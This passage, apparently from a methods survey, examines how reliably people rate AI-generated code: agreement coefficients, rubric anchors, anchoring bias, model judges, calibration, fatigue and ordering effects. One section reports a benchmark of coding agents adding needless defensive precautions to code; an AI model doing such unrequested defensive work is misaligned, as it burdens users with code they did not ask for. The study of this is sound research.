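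People agreed most on the criteria with the most definite answers, which were whether a program does what the assignment asks and whether a summary covers what the function does. The vagueness of the other criteria is a natural explanation for the lower agreement on them, but the items may also have differed more on these two. For example, a few student programs did not compile, and such extreme cases raise alpha without making the criterion clearer.

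Raters can agree well on very narrow questions. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) tests whether coding agents follow a project's rules for contributors, using 823 automated checks. Two raters audited 150 of the checks by answering questions such as whether a check encoded the rule it was supposed to enforce. They agreed on 94% of accept-or-reject verdicts, with a kappa of 0.72, and kappa for the individual questions ranged from 0.72 to 0.93. However, raters can answer this kind of question by comparing a check with a written rule, and they have no such rule for deciding whether a program is well designed.

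The students' grades also fit this explanation. They agreed most on F and D−, and least on grades from C− to B+, where the rubric was less specific. For example, the correctness rubric described a C-grade program as one that worked on the "majority" of inputs, without saying how large a majority. In the group that agreed best on correctness, all four graders gave the same grade to only two assignments. One contained only the template code that every student had received, and the other either did not compile or crashed.

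Part of this pattern would appear under any rubric, because other graders can disagree with an F only by grading higher, while they can disagree with a C in either direction. But they can also disagree with the highest grades in only one direction, and the students agreed on those much less often than on failing grades. Graders have little room to disagree about whether a program that does not run is a failure, and more room to disagree about what counts as excellent.

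Crupi and colleagues attribute the high agreement in their study to their written guidelines. They had first looked at an older set of ratings by 226 developers, in which alpha for content adequacy was only about 0.2. The guidelines probably helped, but the new study also used longer functions, summaries from newer models and a small group of judges with similar training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the guidelines.

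### How much the items differ

Messer and colleagues calculated two agreement coefficients that are far apart, partly because most of the student programs received good grades. For readability, Gwet's AC2 averaged 0.64, while alpha averaged 0.05. The graders often gave similar grades but did not agree on which programs were more readable, and an experiment that compares programs depends on agreement about how they rank.

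The narrow range of program quality may explain much of the graders' disagreement on correctness, but it can explain little of their disagreement on readability. This rests on a rough calculation that assumes alpha behaves like the ICC here and the graders' scatter stays the same. Doubling the real spread in correctness would raise alpha from 0.22 to about 0.53, but doubling the spread in readability would raise it only from 0.05 to about 0.16. For alpha on readability to reach 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions, the programs would have to differ in readability more than six times as much as they did. Graders would probably scatter less on obviously terrible code, so the calculation somewhat understates how much a wider range would raise alpha.

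A lopsided mix of items does not always produce a low kappa. In the audit of project rules, the raters would have agreed on about 79% of verdicts by chance, almost the same as in the invented set of mostly good patches, where kappa was only 0.31. The auditors' kappa was much higher because they disagreed on 6% of items, compared with 15% in the invented set.

The range of quality also affects how far Kadam's 0.63 applies elsewhere. Kadam's outputs came from four models of very different ability and from many techniques. In the invented experiment, one model writes every program and only the prompt changes, so the programs would probably be more alike. If the spread in quality were half as large and the scatter stayed the same, 0.63 would fall to about 0.30, although the comparison between prompts would be just as precise.

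Researchers can also choose items that differ on the property they want to study. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) examines unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, such as needless precautions in the code. The researchers sampled 800 runs that had completed their tasks, favouring tasks with both a run that contained such work and a run that did not. Twenty developers, who did not know which model had produced each run, rated 80 runs each, so every run received two ratings. This selection increases the contrast being studied, whereas adding a few very bad programs does not.

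### Reviewers' experience and workplace

Grading experience made little difference to how well the students agreed. Those with up to a year of experience agreed about as well as those with none, and only three students had more than a year, too few for a firm comparison. The two groups made up mostly of undergraduates agreed least, with average alphas just below zero. The group with the most PhD students averaged only 0.19, so more education did not raise agreement to a useful level.

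Working at the same company may matter more. In Schnappinger and colleagues' study, 9.9% of pairs of experts from one company gave ratings that were far apart, compared with 17.2% of pairs overall. Colleagues who review one another's code may come to share a standard. They may also have rated different code from other participants, because only a company's employees and people with special permission could see its commercial code. Experts who know a business well may find its code easier to judge. The researchers found no similar difference for other groups, so this company may also be an exception.

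All of Kadam's raters worked at one company too, including the three later engineers. A panel drawn from several companies might agree less without being worse. If each company has its own idea of good code, a panel from one company will agree well on a standard that maintainers elsewhere may not share. The right panel depends on whose maintenance work the ratings are supposed to predict.

### Larger items

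A larger item gives reviewers more features to weigh, and they may notice or emphasise different ones. Four graders gave one student project a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+ for correctness. The project completed all the basic tasks and some of the optional ones, but it also opened three windows, one of which did nothing visible. The two strict graders penalised the extra windows heavily, while the two lenient ones concentrated on the tasks.

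Code quality can vary even within a single class. In Schnappinger and colleagues' study, two professionals gave nearly opposite answers to all five statements about one class. The class contained both simple and complex methods, and its variable names were unclear but its documentation was good. The researchers found they could defend either professional's answer to every statement.

The study used single classes as a compromise, because shorter pieces of code might not give experts enough context and whole packages would have taken too long to read. But experts could not judge from a single class how it fitted the rest of the system, including whether it duplicated code elsewhere. The study therefore provides good evidence about maintainability within a file, but hardly any about design quality across a system.

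*ICAE-Bench* uses whole repositories, and its annotators score design quality. It lets agents choose their own module structure, interfaces and dependencies, so very different designs can pass the same tests. Reviewers have no single correct structure to compare with and must decide which trade-offs they prefer, so agreement is probably harder to reach. However, none of these studies had the same reviewers judge small and large items by the same criteria, so the effect of size alone is unknown.

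### Different standards or unsteady ones

Two reviewers may disagree because they have different but stable standards, or because neither applies a standard consistently. Asking each reviewer to rate the same item twice helps distinguish these causes.

Messer and colleagues repeated one assignment in each grader's second batch. They told graders that there might be duplicates because students had worked in pairs. Of the 28 graders, 22 did not notice the repeat, and only one of those 22 gave it the same four grades as before. In interviews afterwards, 24 of the 28 said they had graded consistently.

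A grader's two attempts differed on average by 1.79 steps for correctness, 1.57 for documentation, 1.36 for readability and 1.25 for elegance, where A to A− is one step. These averages seem to include the six graders who noticed the repeat.

Inconsistency this large within each grader could cause much of the disagreement between graders. If four graders shared a standard but were each this inconsistent, their grades for one assignment would typically span about 1.8 times the gap between one grader's two attempts, or about 3.3 steps for correctness and 2.3 for elegance. Messer and colleagues call a span of more than three steps poor, so graders with identical standards could easily have exceeded that on correctness.

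Individual graders were more consistent in their own marks for elegance and readability than for correctness, but they agreed less with each other (their alphas were lower). Messer and colleagues suggest that experienced programmers have firm preferences about code quality, which would produce this pattern. The explanation is plausible, though it rests on one repeated assignment per grader.

Written feedback shows such preferences. One project received a C, a B−, an A− and an A++ for elegance. The grader who gave the A− praised a solid implementation, while the one who gave the C objected to repetition and thought some functions belonged in a shared parent class. Both comments could be accurate, and the grade depends on how much repetition matters to the grader.

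The professionals also weighed the same features differently. In 24 cases, they gave identical answers to the four narrower statements but disagreed about overall maintainability. Such cases were few, and the professionals had much in common. Across all ratings, the overall answer correlated strongly with whether the meaning was clear (0.80), and almost as strongly with the other three statements. Many professionals also complained about the same things in their comments, such as missing explanations and commented-out code. But the high correlations may partly reflect general impressions, since an expert who dislikes a class may mark it down on everything.

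When a single score covers several qualities, each reviewer decides how much weight to give each one. In *ParanoiaEval*, developers rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale that covered maintainability, running time and the corrections still needed. Two developers could agree about every quality and still give different scores, because one may care most about speed and the other about ease of future changes.

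When each reviewer rates both conditions, differences in strictness cancel out, but differences in taste cancel less reliably. If one reviewer likes many small files and another dislikes them, they may disagree about which prompt produced better code, and the result may depend on who was on the panel.

Some disagreement comes from mistakes in preparing the code or following the instructions. While anonymising the assignments, Messer and colleagues accidentally left extra files in some of them, which stopped the programs from compiling. They told graders to delete the files and grade again, but some may not have done so. One affected project received two Fs, an A and an A+ for correctness. In *VeeReview*, one rater tended to label requirements and acceptance checks according to whether the project had merged the pull request, despite instructions not to. Trying out the procedure on a few items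 first could catch problems like these.

### Combining conflicting ratings

Schnappinger and colleagues used an algorithm to combine the experts' ratings into one consensus label for each class. Each rating starts with a weight, which is lower if the reviewer worked unusually fast or gave contradictory answers. The algorithm then works out the most probable label for each class, estimates how often each expert departs from those labels, and uses that estimate to adjust the expert's influence. It repeats these steps until the results stop changing.

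Using an algorithm to combine experts' ratings into a consensus label is reasonable if every class has a true label and experts sometimes miss it by mistake. It is less suitable if the experts have different standards. Suppose five physicists and a web developer rate a set of numerical routines. The algorithm would probably adopt the physicists' labels and treat the web developer as unreliable. If physicists will maintain the code, that is the right result, but only by luck, because the algorithm has no information about who the maintainers are. A consensus label also hides how much the experts disagreed, so researchers who use one should publish the original ratings as well.

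### Agreement between people and model judges

Some papers report how well a model judge agrees with people, which does not directly measure how well people agree with one another. In *PrismaCoder* (2026), 20 annotators and three model judges scored 100 samples of Python and HTML. Alpha between a judge and the human ratings was 0.30 to 0.51 when everyone gave one overall score, and 0.86 to 0.92 when everyone used a detailed rubric. The annotators probably agreed fairly well with one another when they used the rubric, because values near 0.9 would be almost impossible if their scores were mostly noise.

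A model judge may agree with a person better than another person does. Kadam's ratings agreed with the main model judge's at a weighted kappa of 0.74, and with the second engineer's at 0.63. The judge's scores may have matched Kadam's preferences more closely or varied less at random, so the higher agreement does not show that the judge was better at recognising maintainable code. If the reliability of one person's ratings is 0.63, a judge with the same standard and no random variation would correlate with those ratings at √0.63, or about 0.79. The judge's 0.74 was therefore close to the highest agreement that the human ratings allowed.

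### How often studies report agreement

Most studies of generated code have no human ratings to check for agreement. In Kadam's review of 628 studies, 17% used any human evaluation. The share was 32% for studies of prompting but only 8% for studies of multi-agent systems.

Studies that do use human raters often omit the figures needed to judge agreement. Nearly half of the papers in Caban's hand-picked sample, for instance, reported no chance-corrected coefficient. Older research on maintainability has the same problem. Schnappinger and colleagues note that two earlier prediction models relied on ratings by a single expert, so agreement could not be measured. A third used three experts but did not describe exactly how they assigned their labels.

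A team planning an experiment therefore has few published figures to rely on, and these depend heavily on the reviewers and the code. The best guide is a pilot in which several of the intended reviewers independently rate a small batch of programs from the experiment's own conditions. If they rate some of the programs again a few weeks later, the team can also learn whether reviewers disagree because their standards differ or because each reviewer's own ratings change over time.

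## What rubrics and scale anchors do to scores

When a rubric is vague, each reviewer decides what a score means. Researchers can prevent this with scale anchors, which are descriptions or examples that fix the meaning of a given score. Scale anchors tend to raise agreement because reviewers interpret the scores the same way. Anchoring bias is a separate effect, in which a score or verdict that a reviewer has already seen influences their own. It also tends to raise agreement, because reviewers who have seen the same score are pulled toward it.

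### Writing scale anchors

Suppose the team in the invented example asks reviewers to score "good design, 1 to 5". One reviewer may look for short functions and another for few dependencies, and neither knows how good a 4 has to be. The team could instead ask about a specific change. For the program that totals each customer's orders from a file, it could ask how much code a maintainer would have to edit if the file's columns moved.

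| Score | Scale anchor |
|---|---|
| 1 | One block reads the file, adds up the orders and prints the totals, and it refers to columns throughout |
| 3 | A separate function reads the file, but other functions also refer to columns by position |
| 5 | Only the function that reads the file refers to its columns |

Reviewers would use 2 and 4 for programs that fall between these descriptions. The rubric could also include code. This program would score 3:

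```python
def read_orders(path):
    return [line.split(",") for line in open(path)]

def add_up(rows):
    totals = {}
    for row in rows:
        totals[row[0]] = totals.get(row[0], 0) + float(row[2])
    return totals
```

The second function takes the customer from column 0 and the amount from column 2, so it would have to change too. This version would score 5, because only `read_orders` would change:

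```python
def read_orders(path):
    for line in open(path):
        customer, _, amount = line.split(",")
        yield customer, float(amount)

def add_up(orders):
    totals = {}
    for customer, amount in orders:
        totals[customer] = totals.get(customer, 0) + amount
    return totals
```

These anchors cover only one aspect of design and suit only tasks that read a file. To cover all 60 tasks, the team would need either more general wording, which would leave more room for disagreement, or separate anchors for each kind of task, which would take longer to write.

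Examples can also be unclear. The rubric in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) illustrates both ends of each scale with a few lines of code. For modularity, the upper end has separate `load` and `save` functions. The lower end, "integrated and disorganized", has a `run` function that calls `load` and `save`. Many developers would consider that modular too, so a team should try its examples on a few reviewers before using them.

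### Whether rubrics make reviewers agree

Most of the evidence comes from education. Jönsson and Svingby reviewed 75 studies and, according to a summary by Messer and colleagues, found that rubrics can make assessment more reliable if they are analytic (with a separate score for each quality), specific to the topic, and accompanied by examples or training. In a later experiment by Jönsson and others, teachers of English and mathematics agreed slightly more when they graded analytically than when they gave one overall judgement.

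*What do we know about rubrics used in higher education?* finds no conclusive evidence on how to create or validate a rubric for university courses, and argues that the usual recommendations are based on anecdotes.

A shared rubric does not by itself ensure that graders agree. The students in Messer and colleagues' experiment all used the same rubric and still barely agreed on elegance or readability. Messer and colleagues also describe an engineering course in which teaching assistants and the course leader matched on only 49.4% of ratings, using a rubric with four levels for most criteria. In a physics course, assistants' grades for lab reports did not correlate with the scores trained raters later gave the same reports.

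Training seems to make graders more consistent, though the studies are small. Messer and colleagues cite a workshop that reduced the variation in teaching assistants' grades. They also describe an engineering course in which tutors' marks varied less after the tutors graded two benchmark assignments from earlier years and discussed their marks in groups.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) hints at what training adds to a written rubric. People and a language model used the same rubric to rate feedback on students' answers about code. Only the people had practised together beforehand, and they agreed with one another much more than with the model. People who practise together can develop rules that aren't in the rubric, and a new reviewer with only the rubric would not know them. That may explain the difference in agreement, but the model may also have been a worse judge.

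The best-documented rubric for code quality was designed for teaching. *Understanding code quality for introductory courses* (Stegeman, 2015) describes its development. Stegeman and colleagues found 401 suggestions in three software engineering handbooks and sorted them into twenty topics. They also interviewed three instructors and recorded them thinking aloud as they judged student programs, which produced 178 statements about code quality. *Designing a Rubric for Feedback on Code Quality in Programming Courses* (2016) reports that the resulting rubric seemed complete for the assignments on which the researchers tried it. This is evidence that the rubric covers what teachers care about in beginners' code, but not that two reviewers would give the same scores or that it covers the design of larger systems.

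Splitting a judgement into many small ones can produce high agreement. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of tests for coding agents, uses rubric items that each check one thing and can be understood on their own. Across 1,306 such judgements, the kappas between three model judges ranged from 0.74 to 0.84. On 200 rubric gradings, two models agreed with humans at kappas of 0.78 and 0.84. *SWE Atlas* attributes the agreement between judges to the narrow items, which is plausible, but it did not compare them with a vaguer version of the same rubric.

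### When reviewers have already seen a score

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) gives the classic account of anchoring bias. People who adjust an initial value to reach their own estimate usually adjust too little, even if that value is irrelevant.

*Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin, 2022) tested this with 206 students and 50 professionals. Each participant rated how hard one short Java method was to understand, from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). Before seeing the method, some read that an expert system had rated it 3, some read that the system had rated it 8, and the rest saw no rating. The expert system did not exist. The table shows the students' average ratings.

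| Rating they read beforehand | Easy method | Hard method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.56 | 4.67 |
| None | 4.00 | 5.25 |
| 8 | 3.25 | 6.22 |

For the hard method, the false ratings moved the average by 1.55 points, or about 0.3 points for each point of difference between the false ratings. The easy method showed no such pattern, and its median was 2 in all three groups. Across all participants and both methods, the effect was statistically significant.

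Wyrich and colleagues conclude that professionals are just as susceptible to anchoring as students. The evidence for this is thin, because the groups of professionals had 2 to 14 members, too few to reveal anything but a very large difference from students. In an earlier experiment with 43 students, Wyrich and others showed a made-up score beside the code. The score had a large effect on how understandable the students thought the code was (*d* = −1.29), but did not change how well they understood it.

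As with source labels, a number that shifts both conditions equally does little harm to the comparison, but one that differs between conditions, such as a model judge's score beside each program, can distort it. Suppose the judge overrates production programs by 0.5 points relative to throwaway ones, and reviewers move 30% of the way from their own score towards the judge's. If the true difference is 0.2 points, the reviewers' scores will differ by 0.35, even if the reviewers cannot see the prompts.

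### Better judgement or convergence

A study at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering tested AI help for people rating model-written code. The researchers collected over 2,400 ratings of qualities such as readability and modularity, for code in five programming languages. Raters worked either without AI or with AI feedback based on the rubric, which was meant to clarify the guidelines and leave the decision to the rater. The feedback raised Cronbach's alpha, which here measures the reliability of the raters' average, by up to 0.19.

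The researchers attribute the gain to clearer guidelines and report that the raters kept their useful differences of opinion. Feedback that explains what "modularity" means could well remove needless disagreement, but alpha would also rise if the raters followed the same suggestion without judging any better. The researchers also see a benefit in the close correlation between readability and understandability scores when raters had the feedback (ρ = 0.85). The two qualities overlap, but feedback that praises or faults both together could produce the same correlation.

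*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how far people follow a model's suggestions when they label text. In this preregistered experiment, 410 crowdworkers chose labels for quotes from community discussions, with five people per quote. The main comparison used 200 quotes about health and vaccination. Without help, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. When workers saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%. All five workers chose 8% of GPT-4's labels without help and 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance.

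Seeing GPT-4's suggestions changed how workers labelled the quotes. The label for people who based their vaccine decisions on data went from 4 quotes to 19. GPT-4's measured accuracy (F1) rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers scored it against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Workers who saw the suggestions were more confident, but no faster. Schroeder and colleagues point out that showing several people the same suggestions inherently raises their agreement.

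The suggestions may still have improved the workers' judgments by drawing attention to labels they would have missed, but no independent expert checked which labels were right. Schroeder and colleagues also note that specialists might resist suggestions more than crowdworkers do, and the feedback in the workshop study may have been less direct than a ready-made label.

An agreement coefficient cannot distinguish better judgement from convergence, as a simple model shows. Suppose one reviewer's unaided scores have a reliability of 0.30. All reviewers then see the same suggested score for each program and give a score halfway between it and their own judgement. The suggested scores vary as much across programs as the unaided scores do.

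| Suggested score | Reliability of one reviewer | Correlation with true quality, one reviewer | Correlation with true quality, average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Unrelated to quality | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Correlates with quality at 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

Useless suggestions more than double the reliability while making the scores less accurate. They also make extra reviewers less helpful, because averaging cannot remove an error that all reviewers share. Good suggestions improve both reliability and accuracy, so a team cannot tell from a rise in reliability alone whether its suggestions are good or useless.

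### An audit that began with the model's answer

People who check a model's labels face the same risk. In their study of how well agents build on agent-written code, Patel and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4 Pro to label how each agent's code differed from the human version. Their finding about input checks and error handling depends on these labels, so they audited 50 of them. The auditor saw the model's label and reasoning alongside both versions of the code, then decided whether the label was correct.

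Patel and colleagues chose this procedure because labelling from scratch would have been too hard. Such labelling often requires knowledge of the project, such as whether a certain value can ever be false, and the 50 cases came from 29 projects. They call the result a "verification audit" and report a confirmation rate instead of an agreement coefficient.

The auditor confirmed the distinction that mattered, whether the agent had changed input checks or error handling, in 48 of the 50 cases. In seven of those 48, the auditor changed the exact label without affecting that distinction, so the auditor was not simply approving everything.

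However, the judge may have been right less often than the 96% confirmation rate suggests. If it was right in 80% of cases, and the auditor accepted every correct label and four out of five wrong ones, the rate would still be 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 96%. The auditor could have accepted that many wrong labels, since the projects were unfamiliar and the judge's reasoning may have sounded plausible.

Labels from a second model provide some reassurance. When Patel and colleagues had Kimi K2.6 label the cases in their analysis, the association with input checks and error handling remained, with an odds ratio of 1.70 instead of 1.83. This check did not depend on the auditor, though two models can make the same mistake. A future audit could measure how often the auditor accepts wrong labels by deliberately swapping some in, with matching explanations.

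### How higher agreement can reduce validity

Scale anchors can also raise agreement while lowering validity. Reviewers usually agree most easily on criteria they can count, such as whether every function has a description or stays under 20 lines. A rubric made of these would produce very consistent scores, but a static analyser could produce them with less effort. The scores would also not reflect the duplicated helper or badly placed database call that the team needed experts to find.

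Suppose that reviewers' overall impressions measure maintainability with only random error and have a reliability of 0.30. Suppose also that a checklist has a reliability of 0.90, but what it measures correlates with maintainability at only 0.5. A single reviewer's score would then correlate with maintainability at 0.55 for the overall impression and 0.47 for the checklist. Averaging four reviewers' scores would raise these correlations to 0.79 and 0.49. The checklist would therefore be the worse measure of maintainability, even though it scores higher on every agreement coefficient.

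This example favors scores based on impressions because it treats their errors as random. Reviewers who imagine different maintainers, or who all overrate long comments, also make systematic errors. A good rubric can correct these by naming the maintainers and the changes they are likely to make, so adding structure does not always reduce validity.

A rubric can determine the result in advance. If the anchor for a 5 mentioned logging and separate files, the production programs would probably win because the rubric rewards what that prompt tends to produce. Ellison reports a related criticism from education in *A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking*, that rubrics encourage students to comply with the listed criteria. A model that has the rubric in its prompt could do the same. As a safeguard, the team can collect an overall score before reviewers see the detailed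 criteria. If the overall scores and the rubric scores favor different prompts, the team should find out what the rubric leaves out.

Liu and colleagues found in a study of teachers' messages that agreement and quality can diverge, at least for text. Three people and five models coded the messages using a list of 72 categories. The researchers measured the overlap between two coders as the number of categories both assigned divided by the number either assigned. Overlap averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model, so the models did worse by the usual standard.

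However, the blinded expert chose the person's categories and the model's about equally often. In the 515 comparisons between a person and a model with a clear preference, the expert chose the person's categories in 51.5% and the model's in 48.5%. The rate varied widely between models, from 58.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 37.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

For some categories, the human coders agreed moderately well with one another, yet the expert more often sided with the models. When only one side had applied the category for English language skills, the expert endorsed 61% of the models' uses and 30% of the human coders'. Liu and colleagues conclude that the human coders shared too narrow an interpretation, which the coders' three rounds of joint practice may have helped to spread. For a category about adapting support to students' levels, the expert instead favored the human coders, endorsing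 86% of their uses and 27% of the models'.

The study relied on one expert, and the figures for single categories often came from fewer than 20 comparisons. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have sided with the human coders. The results therefore cannot establish that the human consensus was wrong, but they show that an independent expert can disagree with a consensus among trained coders, which could also happen in reviews of code.

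### Calibration and discussion

In calibration, reviewers practise on the same items and compare their scores before the main rating begins. *Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Two people separately rated 20 pieces of AI feedback to science students and discussed every difference until they agreed. They then independently rated a random 20% of the full set. Kappa was between 0.66 and 0.88 on the criteria where scores varied enough to calculate it. They divided the remaining items between them.

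These kappas come from independent ratings made after the discussion, so they are a fair estimate of how well the two raters agreed during the main work. They do not show whether a third person using the same rubric would agree with them. A team can check this by giving the final rubric to a reviewer who did not attend the practice sessions.

In the invented example, the practice programs should come from tasks outside the 60. Otherwise reviewers would discuss some of the programs before rating them in the main experiment, and would remember the group's verdict. After the discussion, the team can revise the scale anchors, test them on a new batch of outside programs, and leave them unchanged for the main experiment.

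If reviewers are to see AI feedback, they should first record a score without it. The team can then calculate agreement from the first scores and see how far each reviewer's score changed afterwards. This doesn't show whether the changes were improvements, but the team can learn more by giving half the reviewers feedback from one model and half from another. Agreement should rise mostly within each half if the feedback only pulls reviewers towards a suggestion, but also between the halves if it clarifies the rubric. The test is imperfect because models share tendencies. In Liu and colleagues' study, pairs of models overlapped at 0.37 to 0.68, more than people overlapped with models. Comparing the scores from before and after feedback with the time developers take to make a real change would provide stronger evidence.

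If reviewers discuss programs during the main experiment, the most senior or most confident person may sway the rest. With enough reviewers, the team could form two panels that discuss the same programs separately. Comparing the panels' final scores would show how much the consensus depends on who is on the panel.

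## Reviewer fatigue and the order of items

Calibration can give reviewers a common standard at the start, but they may not apply it to the hundredth program as they did to the first. Fatigue is a decline in attention as a reviewer spends longer on the task. Drift is a gradual change in a reviewer's standard, such as becoming more lenient after reading many poor programs. Carry-over is the effect of one item on the judgement of a later one, especially when both solve the same task.

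| | Trace in the scores | Trace in other data |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | More scatter late in a session, with recovery after a break | Less time per line, shorter comments |
| Drift | Repeated items score consistently higher or lower the second time, even after a break | Often none |
| Carry-over | A program's score depends on whether the reviewer has already seen the other solution | Less time on the second solution |

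### Evidence from the search for bugs

Most of the evidence on order comes from people looking for bugs. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, about two thirds of them software developers, to review a change to five short Java files. They planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for some participants chosen at random.

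One bug was a condition that did not cover a case described in the documentation. Of the 56 people who saw it in the first file, 34 (61%) found it, compared with 18 of the 50 (36%) who saw it in the last. The odds of finding it were 64% lower in the last file. The other bug was a missing `break` statement, which 52% found in the first file and 43% in the last, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.346).

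Fregnan and colleagues suggest that reviewers can recognise a missing `break` as a pattern, whereas to find the first bug they have to compare the code with its documentation. If so, position may also affect ratings of design, which depend on comparing parts of a program. But the experiment had only one bug of each kind. The whole change was only about 250 lines long, so participants may have been saving effort more than getting tired.

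Records from real projects suggest a weaker effect. In 219,476 pull requests, Fregnan and colleagues found that later files received fewer comments (ρ = −0.20). *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) found that the share of files needing bug fixes rose only from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. Its measure is crude, since it counts a file as buggy if the next pull request to change it included a commit to that file with a word such as "fix" in its message. Only large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so a file's position also partly reflects the size of its pull request.

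A longer experiment gives a better view of fatigue. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019), 50 people, 46 of them professional developers, reviewed one small change and then two large ones in random order. On average, they spent 30.0 minutes on the first large review and found 3.7 bugs, then spent 20.7 minutes on the second and found 3.0.

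Reviewers spent 31% less time on the second review but found only 19% fewer bugs, so they found more bugs per hour. They may have been tired and skimming, but they had also practiced with the tool and the unfamiliar project. Another 37 people dropped out during the large reviews. On average, they had done worse on the small review, so the results from people who finished probably understate fatigue.

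The older figures on speed and session length come from Smart Bear, which sold a code review tool. The company collected data on 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco over ten months, and its founder confirmed to Dr. Dobb's that the developers used its tool. According to the company's account in CM Crossroads, the number of bugs logged per thousand lines fell sharply when a review exceeded 200 lines. The company recommends reviewing at most 400 lines at a time, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour.

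The account derives its one-hour limit from these two figures, since reviewing 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes an hour. It says that many other studies support the limit but names none. The fall in bugs per thousand lines is also weak evidence of tiredness. If reviewers logged four bugs whatever the length, the rate would fall from 40 per thousand lines in a 100-line review to 10 in a 400-line review. The limits are sensible precautions, but these data do not show where attention starts to fail.

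### Review load from AI-written code

Recent work on AI-written pull requests shows that reviewers' habits change, though findings differ on the direction. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. More rounds mean more work, but the figure does not show whether reviewers paid less attention.

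*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the same reviewers approved more agent-written pull requests over time and commented less. The reviewers may have become more lenient, or the agents may have improved, in which case higher approval would be reasonable. A rating experiment can avoid this ambiguity because its items are fixed and the researcher can randomise their order.

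Agarwal and colleagues' own data seem to point the other way. The share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards about 14% in early 2026. This share measures only whether anyone reviewed the code, so reviewers could still have become more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues also found that some of their trends reversed under equally defensible choices, such as whether to count the developer who started the agent as an independent reviewer.

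### From finding bugs to rating quality

None of these studies measured how fatigue changes a quality rating. Baum and colleagues told participants to look only for correctness errors, partly because people agree less about what counts as a maintainability problem. There is little direct evidence on ratings. METR found no clear ordering effect in its maintainers' reviews (coefficient 0.016, standard error 0.037). Messer and colleagues found that graders marked a duplicated assignment inconsistently, but did not show that fatigue was the reason.

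Bug counts are also a poor way to predict whether fatigue would raise or lower ratings. A tired reviewer finds fewer bugs, but may rate a program too high after overlooking its faults or too low out of impatience. Some may give every program a 3, which would shrink the difference in ratings between conditions.

### When one condition writes longer code

Fatigue would mostly add noise if it affected both conditions equally. But changing the prompt or model often changes the length of the generated programs, and longer programs take more attention to review.

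In the invented example, suppose the throwaway programs average 40 lines and the production programs 160. Reviewers start from 5 and take off half a point for each fault they notice. The throwaway programs have 4 faults on average and the production programs 3.6, spread evenly through the code. Attentive reviewers would notice every fault and give average scores of 3.0 to the throwaway programs and 3.2 to the production programs, so the true difference is 0.2.

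Late in a session, the reviewers still read the first 80 lines of each program carefully but miss a third of the faults after that. This doesn't affect the throwaway programs, which are no longer than 80 lines. On average, the production programs have 1.8 faults in their second half and reviewers miss 0.6 of them, which raises the average score by 0.3.

| When reviewers read the program | Throwaway | Production | Production's lead |
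|---|---|---|---|
| First half of a session | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Second half of a session | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole session | 3.0 | 3.35 | 0.35 |

Random order does not remove this bias, because it gives each condition the same share of late positions but a late position affects the scores of longer programs more. Adding reviewers does not help either if they tire in the same way. If tired reviewers instead marked long programs down out of impatience, the error would favour the throwaway prompt.

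Baum and colleagues' experiment suggests that the size of a change can make a large difference to how often reviewers find a bug. Reviewers found a pair of swapped arguments 76% of the time in the small change. They found two bugs of the same type 36% and 32% of the time in a large change, when it was the first large one they reviewed. The small change always came first, though, so some of the difference may be because reviewers were fresher.

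Adjusting the scores for length can remove a real effect. The prompt causes the extra length, and if longer programs are harder to maintain, that is part of what the team wants to measure. Limiting each session by lines of code instead of by number of programs is safer. Two programs from each condition come to 400 lines, or about an hour at the vendor's recommended speed. At that rate, rating all 120 programs would take each reviewer 30 hours. Rating may be faster than looking for bugs, but the team would probably still need to divide the tasks among reviewers, giving both programs for a task to the same person.

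### Two solutions to the same task

The drawback of having one reviewer rate both programs for a task is carry-over. After reading one solution, the reviewer understands the problem and may find the next solution easier to follow. The reviewer may also compare the two, so that a tidy program makes a messy one look worse.

Alternating which program comes first removes only the first of these effects. The table shows production's lead if each effect is worth 0.1 points.

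| Type of carry-over | Production first | Throwaway first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Familiarity raises the score of whichever program comes second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Contrast lowers a throwaway program read second and raises a production program read second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Contrast produces the same lead in both orders, so a test for an order effect would not detect it. The team can check for contrast by analysing only the first program each reviewer saw for each task. Those scores contain no carry-over from the other solution, and here they would give the true lead of 0.2. The estimate would be less precise, because it uses half the data and differences in reviewers' severity no longer cancel within a task.

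### Ordering the items

A fixed order can badly distort the ratings. Suppose that reviewers become steadily stricter, by a total of 0.4 points over the experiment, and rate all the throwaway programs before the production ones. The production programs then lose an average of 0.2 points relative to the throwaway ones, and the true difference disappears. Each of the following measures addresses part of the problem.

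| Measure | What it can do | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A separate random order for each reviewer | Keeps drift from favouring one condition on average | Fatigue that affects longer programs more |
| Equal numbers from each condition in every session | Removes differences between sessions, such as a tired Friday afternoon | Changes within a session |
| The two solutions to a task in different sessions | Weakens the memory of the first solution | Reviewers may still recognise the task |
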